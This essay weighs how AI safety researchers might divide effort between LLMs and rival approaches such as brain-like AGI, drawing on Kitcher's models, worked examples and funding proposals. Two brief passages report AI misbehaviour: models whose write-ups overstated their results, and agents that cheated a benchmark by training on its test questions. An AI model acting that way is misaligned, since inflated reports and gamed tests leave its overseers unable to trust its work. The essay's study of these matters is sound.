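Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how much warning people would get of a new approach to AI. Safety researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone can settle that. A sensible choice depends on how likely a change of approach is, how much each extra researcher adds to a crowded subject, and, more than one might expect, how much of today's work would carry over to the new approach.

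### How likely is a change of approach?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a rule of thumb for people who think that powerful AI needs a new approach and must therefore be far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he relies on Lindy's law, the idea that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last big advance came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is

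*P* = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

The formula treats today as a random moment in the gap between two advances, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within *t* years if that share is above *a*/(*a* + *t*).

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. Setting *a* to 9 gives a 25 percent chance of an equally big advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 percent chance of an advance on that scale within a little over five years. Many people who expect LLMs alone to be enough think powerful AI will take about that long, so Alexander concludes that needing a new approach is no reason to relax.

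The answer depends heavily on which advance we count from. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the multilayer perceptron in 1967 to LLMs that reason step by step in 2024. Counting from 2024 gives a 25 percent chance within eight months, while counting from 1967 gives a 25 percent chance within about 20 years. Alexander has a reason to choose 2017, since critics such as LeCun usually say the field went wrong with LLMs. But few people would have chosen that date at the time, because the transformer's importance became clear only later. Its successor may likewise already have been published in a paper that hardly anyone has read.

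Alexander thinks his rule is, if anything, too slow. Discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects have roughly cancelled out in the past. AI now has far more researchers than before. He also expects less delay between an invention and its use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to build bigger systems, and they now have the computers to do that.

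A more serious weakness is that a big advance may not replace LLMs. Two of the advances on Alexander's list, training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning, made LLMs better. He also argues that the leading companies won't risk a new approach while LLMs keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried the proposals they already had. If he is right, the chance of a switch depends mostly on whether LLMs stop improving, which a formula based on waiting times doesn't measure. His 25 percent is a better estimate of the chance that a serious rival to LLMs will exist in three years than of the chance that one will have replaced them.

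Many researchers expect LLMs to fall short. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They answered before LLM-based systems settled famous mathematical problems and nearly solved the ARC puzzles, and some might answer differently now. The question was also about scaling alone, so someone who expects LLMs to succeed after two or three new ideas could agree with the majority and still think that today's safety research studies the right systems. Greenblatt, for example, doubts that scaling alone will be enough, but he expects most of the alternatives to arrive gradually.

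The gaps between past advances would be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems began to invent new approaches themselves. They are not doing so yet, judging by the Epoch AI experiment in which two models failed to match a training method that people had recently developed. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

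AI agents are quickly getting better at refining existing models. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* describes a test in which agents took partly trained models and carried out the later stages of their training. The best agent's models scored 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the untouched models and 51.1 percent for versions made by human teams. An agent from September 2025 scored 9.9 percent. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation now do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, though tasks that agents do badly could still hold back the whole process. Most of this help goes to work on LLMs, so it could delay a change of approach by making the current one improve faster.

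These sources aren't enough to reliably estimate the chance that the first dangerous AI will not be an LLM. Estimates of 5 percent and 50 percent are both defensible. An estimate close to zero, or a plan that depends on one, is much harder to defend.

### Kitcher's chemists

Philosophers of science have studied how a group should divide its effort when one method looks better than another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy-like parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist a better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but the group never finds the structure, because only model-building would have revealed it and nobody tried it.

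Kitcher then asks how a ruler with complete control of the chemists would assign them. In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* researchers is

*p*[1 − exp(−*kn*)]

where *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and *k* is how quickly it responds to effort. The first researcher adds the most and each later one adds less. If there are *N* researchers and the favourite and its rival have prospects *p*₁ and *p*₂, the best number to put on the favourite is

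*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

A split is worthwhile whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. So a group should split if it is large, if its methods respond quickly to effort, or if the two methods are about equally promising.

Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which keeps the algebra simple. This assumption fits safety research better than chemistry, because chemists might well find the same structure in two ways, while only one approach can produce the first dangerous AI.

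### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose there are ten safety researchers, and the first dangerous AI has an 80 percent chance of being an LLM and a 20 percent chance of being something else. Suppose also that *n* researchers who prepare for one of these have a chance of 1 − exp(−0.3*n*) of making it safe in time. All these numbers are invented. If *q* is the chance that an approach comes first, preparing for it contributes

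*q*[1 − exp(−0.3*n*)]

to the overall chance of success. With all ten researchers on LLMs, that chance is 76 percent. With seven on LLMs and three on the rival, it is 70 + 12 = 82 percent. The split does better because the tenth researcher on LLMs adds only 1.4 percentage points, while the first one on the rival adds 5.2. Kitcher's formula puts the ideal number on LLMs at 7.3.

This calculation assumes that research on LLMs would be worthless if the rival came first. Suppose instead that a share *c* of it carries over. If *n* people work on LLMs and *m* on the rival, the rival benefits from the equivalent of *m* + *cn* researchers instead of *m*.

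| Carry-over from LLM work | Success with all ten on LLMs | Best split (LLMs–rival) | Success with best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.0% | 7–3 | 82.1% |
| 10% | 81.2% | 8–2 | 84.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 9–1 | 86.0% |
| 30% | 87.9% | 9–1 | 88.0% |
| 40% | 90.0% | 10–0 | 90.0% |

Hedging loses most of its value well before carry-over is complete. Moving one whole researcher to the rival approach is no longer worthwhile once carry-over reaches about 32 percent. Above about 38 percent, moving even a small part of one person's time isn't worthwhile.

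In the table, raising carry-over from zero to 20 percent adds nine points to the plan that puts everyone on LLMs, while the best possible hedge adds six. A researcher who makes an LLM method work on other kinds of AI may therefore do more good than one who leaves to study a rival approach, if making the method more general has few drawbacks.

The 38 percent threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If the two approaches are equally likely to come first, separate work on the rival is worthwhile until carry-over reaches about 65 percent. If LLMs have a 95 percent chance of coming first, carry-over of about 1 percent is enough to make separate work pointless. So if people are as confident in LLMs as Byrnes says his colleagues are, their decision to all study LLMs follows from their forecast, and any mistake is in the forecast.

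Work on the rival approach, agents that learn from rewards, may also carry over to LLMs, because developers now train LLM agents with a lot of reinforcement learning. If a fifth of each group's work helps the other, the best split goes back from 9–1 to 8–2, and the chance of success rises to about 87 percent.

A similar argument applies to the methods researchers use on a single approach. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that society usually benefits from running several projects on a problem worth solving, because nobody knows which will work. It criticises earlier economic models for assuming that the projects' risks are independent. Two ways of supervising LLMs that rely on readable written reasoning would both fail if that reasoning stopped being readable, so funding both provides less insurance than it seems to.

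### Who would choose the unlikely approach?

Nobody assigns safety researchers to subjects, so some of them have to choose an unpopular one themselves. Kitcher thought ambition might be enough to make researchers spread out. Suppose whoever solves a problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. A researcher using a crowded method can then improve their odds by switching to a less crowded one. If a method's chance of success rises quickly as researchers join it, selfish researchers seeking the prize can come close to the ideal split, but high-minded researchers who all pick the method most likely to succeed do not.

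In a related argument, Strevens (2003, *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*) says that giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first helps to spread researchers across programmes in a way that benefits society, even though the custom looks unfair to a team that finishes a week later.

In the example of the ten researchers, ambition alone would not move anyone to the rival approach. If all ten work on LLMs, each has a 7.6 percent chance of the prize, while anyone who leaves to work alone on the rival has a 5.2 percent chance. But someone who wrongly puts the rival's chance of coming first at 27 percent instead of 20 would expect to gain by switching, and their switch would raise the group's chance of success from 76 to 80 percent. If loyalty leads a few people to overestimate a neglected approach by even this much, it can be enough to get the first of them working on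 it.

Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. If *M* researchers are enough to get everything out of a method, a smaller group of *n* gets

*p*[3(*n*/*M*)² − 2(*n*/*M*)³]

With *M* at 5, one researcher realises about 10 percent of the method's potential and three realise about 65 percent. A researcher who switches alone achieves little, so nobody wants to switch first. Kitcher's remedy is the head of a laboratory, who can change direction and take the graduate students along. He concluded that some "local autocracy" can make science more flexible. LeCun's departure from Meta to set up AMI is similar, because researchers who would never have started such a company alone could join his. Safety research on unpopular approaches has few leaders of this kind, and much of it is done by people working alone or in pairs.

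All these results assume that researchers know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped that assumption. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one with the same potential and the same reward. Each scientist had a position on a map 35 units across and could see only the choices of scientists within a set distance. When they could all see one another, enough of them chose the harder project. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier one, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. Each saw few colleagues on the easy project and wrongly thought it needed more people.

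There is good reason to count who is working on what, as Arb Research does for safety. Someone who reads that LLM agents are attacking companies may assume that too few people are working on the problem, and without a count they can't check.

### When is stubbornness useful?

Kitcher valued stubborn scientists even when they were wrong. By the 1790s only Priestley and a few other chemists still defended phlogiston, and Kitcher thought it "no bad thing" for chemistry that they gave the theory every last chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving a continent would take an impossibly large force. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it was later accepted. Including Priestley makes Kitcher's argument stronger, because the argument then doesn't rest only on scientists who turned out to be right.

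Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, used simulations to study how a group can give up on a good idea too early. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works 50 percent of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. It actually works 50.1 percent of the time. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they prefer to 1,000 patients, then updates their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

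The new drug cures 501 patients in 1,000 on average, but luck typically moves that number up or down by about 16. A few bad rounds can therefore make the better drug look worse. If all the doctors see these results at once, they may all go back to the old drug. Nobody then collects more evidence about the new one, so the mistake is never corrected.

Zollman found two ways to protect the group. If the doctors talk to fewer colleagues, the bad news doesn't reach everyone. If they start with strong opinions, some keep prescribing the new drug despite the bad news. But a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected did worse than a group with only one of these traits, because its members disagreed for too long.

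Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a much wider range of values, and the benefit of talking less mostly disappeared. With ten doctors, the benefit was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and zero at 52.5 percent. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, groups in which all the doctors talked to each other found the right answer 99.12 percent of the time. Groups in which each doctor talked to only two others always found it, but took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

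Temporary variety was necessary in all the models they discuss. They think stubborn or exploratory researchers are a better source of it than limits on communication, because everyone can still use all the evidence. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of mechanisms, including people's reluctance to change what they do.

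The historical evidence is weaker than the simulations. Zollman's main example was stomach ulcers, which bacteria usually cause. In 1954 an eminent gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant kind. On the usual account, his study persuaded doctors to drop the bacterial theory for about 30 years. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the theory by then. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of too much communication leading science astray.

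The simulations fit safety research on unpopular approaches fairly well, since the researchers are few and the evidence is scarce and hard to interpret. Rosenstock and colleagues found that a group can settle on the wrong answer under those conditions. But a stubborn doctor in the simulations helps the others only by producing results that they can see. Lenat persisted with his approach for decades, yet Cycorp published so little that other researchers learned much less from his work than they could have. A founder who keeps an unusual approach secret increases the number of approaches being tried, but safety researchers learn little from it.

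### Byrnes's case for hedging

Byrnes is probably the clearest example of a safety researcher who has chosen the unpopular approach. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he gives what he calls a diplomatic and an undiplomatic reason for not working on LLMs. The diplomatic reason is that nobody yet knows what form AGI will take, so safety researchers should prepare for several possibilities. He thinks research on brain-like AGI gets far fewer resources than research on LLMs, relative to its importance. The undiplomatic reason is that he guesses LLMs will stop improving before they become AGI, though he admits they haven't stopped yet.

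Someone who thinks Byrnes is wrong about LLMs can still accept his diplomatic reason. It assumes only that brain-like AGI is possible, few people are preparing for it, and most work on LLMs wouldn't carry over to it. The same reasoning applies in the example of the ten researchers, where the rival had only a 20 percent chance.

Byrnes also wants his work to help any future engineers who have worked out how the brain learns and are writing a program that does the same, but don't know what reward function to give it. If they notice in time that trial and error has stopped working, he expects them to search the literature for a better reward function, and he wants them to find one.

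He has two rough plans and doubts both. One is to give the AI particular desires directly, such as wanting to obey the law. He worries that these desires won't survive as the AI keeps learning and forms new concepts. The other is to work out how human social instincts such as compassion work and build something similar into the AI's reward. But those instincts may produce decent behaviour only in someone who lives at human speed, among other people, without being much more powerful than they are, and an AI probably wouldn't live like that.

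### Urgency, missing systems and the risk of speeding up a rival

The example of the ten researchers ignores timing. LLMs are already causing trouble, so work on them is urgent. If they will become dangerous first and a rival approach only much later, researchers can work on LLMs now and on the rival afterwards, perhaps with help from LLMs they have learned to trust. Waiting adds little risk if Greenblatt is right that weak versions of a new approach will appear well before strong ones, but it could be catastrophic if Byrnes is right that the interval will be two years at most.

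Urgency is a good argument for putting most safety researchers on LLMs but a weaker one for putting all of them there, because some of the preparation for a rival approach is slow and therefore worth starting early. Ten people can test a new system in a month if somebody gives it to them, but it may take ten years to train a researcher who understands both neuroscience and reinforcement learning.

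The lack of systems to study is a stronger objection. Byrnes compares his year of work on alignment for brain-like AGI to wading through waist-deep mud. He finds neuroscience much easier, because neuroscientists have plenty of experimental results and can be sure that their questions have answers, while researchers working on alignment for brain-like AGI have neither advantage.

Suppose research on the rival responds to effort a third as quickly as research on LLMs, so that *k* in Kitcher's formula is 0.1 for the rival instead of 0.3. With no carry-over, the best split of ten researchers changes from 7–3 to 9–1, which is only half a percentage point better than assigning all ten to LLMs. People who agree with Byrnes about the danger could reasonably conclude they would achieve more by working on LLMs.

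Some existing systems resemble the missing ones. Byrnes says that, for alignment, brain-like AGI has somewhat more in common with the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with LLMs. Anyone can train a small agent of that kind. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 are larger examples of systems that learn a world model. None of them would scheme against its developers, so researchers can't use them to test a remedy for scheming, but can use them to check whether a proposed reward function fails in some simpler way.

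Preparing for a rival approach could also help somebody build it. If a safety researcher works out how the brain learns, a company could use that discovery. Byrnes writes that nearly everyone trying to make AGI safe thinks many of the others' projects would make things worse if they succeeded. He thinks this about many of his colleagues and assumes they think it about him.

The risk would have to be fairly large to cancel the benefit in the example. Suppose the three researchers who study the rival also raise its chance of coming first. With no carry-over, the 7–3 split remains better than putting all ten researchers on LLMs until that chance rises from 20 to about 41 percent. Three people are unlikely to have that much effect in a field full of well-funded companies. But the example leaves out the worst possibility, that their work makes dangerous AI arrive sooner and gives everyone less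 time.

The danger also depends on the subject. A theory of the cortex's learning algorithm could help engineers make a system learn faster without giving them much guidance on what to reward. A theory of why people feel compassion is safer because it offers some guidance on what to reward and little on how to speed up learning. A researcher who wants to hedge safely can study motives first and avoid the learning algorithm, or at least think hard before publishing work on it.

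### Proposals and their funders

Byrnes's own research most directly prepares for the possibility of brain-like AGI. The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute have supported it since August 2022. For 2026, he planned to work on reward functions and training environments, and to identify which parts of a solution people could test in advance. Identifying those parts would help with the lack of systems to test, because other researchers could then choose which experiments are worth running on today's agents.

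A much more expensive proposal is to study the brain in detail and use the results to make AI safer. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* describes three possible benefits. First, adding noise that no human would notice can make a network classify a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave, but human brains resist such noise for reasons nobody fully understands. Second, people are good at working out what someone meant by an ambiguous instruction. Third, neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand complex networks, so their methods may help researchers understand artificial ones.

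The money for this comes mainly from people who want to understand the brain for its own sake. The BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme, has paid for much of the technology, and organisations such as E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech are building tools to map circuits and record activity. Safety researchers could therefore benefit from work they could never afford themselves. But The Transmitter also lists several ways neuroscience has already made AI more capable, including through convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. Better maps would be available to everyone, so this hedge carries more risk of speeding up a rival than Byrnes's work on social instincts does.

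The proposal that takes the fewest resources is to make LLM research carry over better to other systems. A team with a new interpretability method could also try it on a robot model or a game-playing agent and report what failed. Researchers can do this without predicting which approach will win, and the teams that applied sparse coding to recurrent networks and robots have shown that it is practical. They could also measure how well methods carry over instead of guessing. A funder could encourage this by paying for tests on a second kind of system in any grant for LLM work, much as medical funders pay for tests on a second group of patients.

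Funders could also protect some variety directly. About 15 percent of the papers on Arb Research's list need neither an LLM nor any particular kind of network. That is between the example's best share with no carry-over and its best share with 20 percent carry-over, so the total isn't obviously too small. But much of that work is general theory, and very little of it prepares for brain-like AGI or for agents like Silver's. Coefficient Giving, the UK's AI Security Institute and ARIA already fund some research that doesn't assume LLMs. They could set aside a fixed share for approaches with few researchers and, if a critical mass matters, support small teams instead of scattered individuals.

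Such grants should have an end date and require published results, since variety helps a group only if everyone sees the evidence and people eventually act on it. A funder could decide in advance what would change the share. For example, it would move money towards a non-LLM system as soon as one began to match LLMs at useful work, and would have a good reason to cut back if five more years passed without any sign of such a system.
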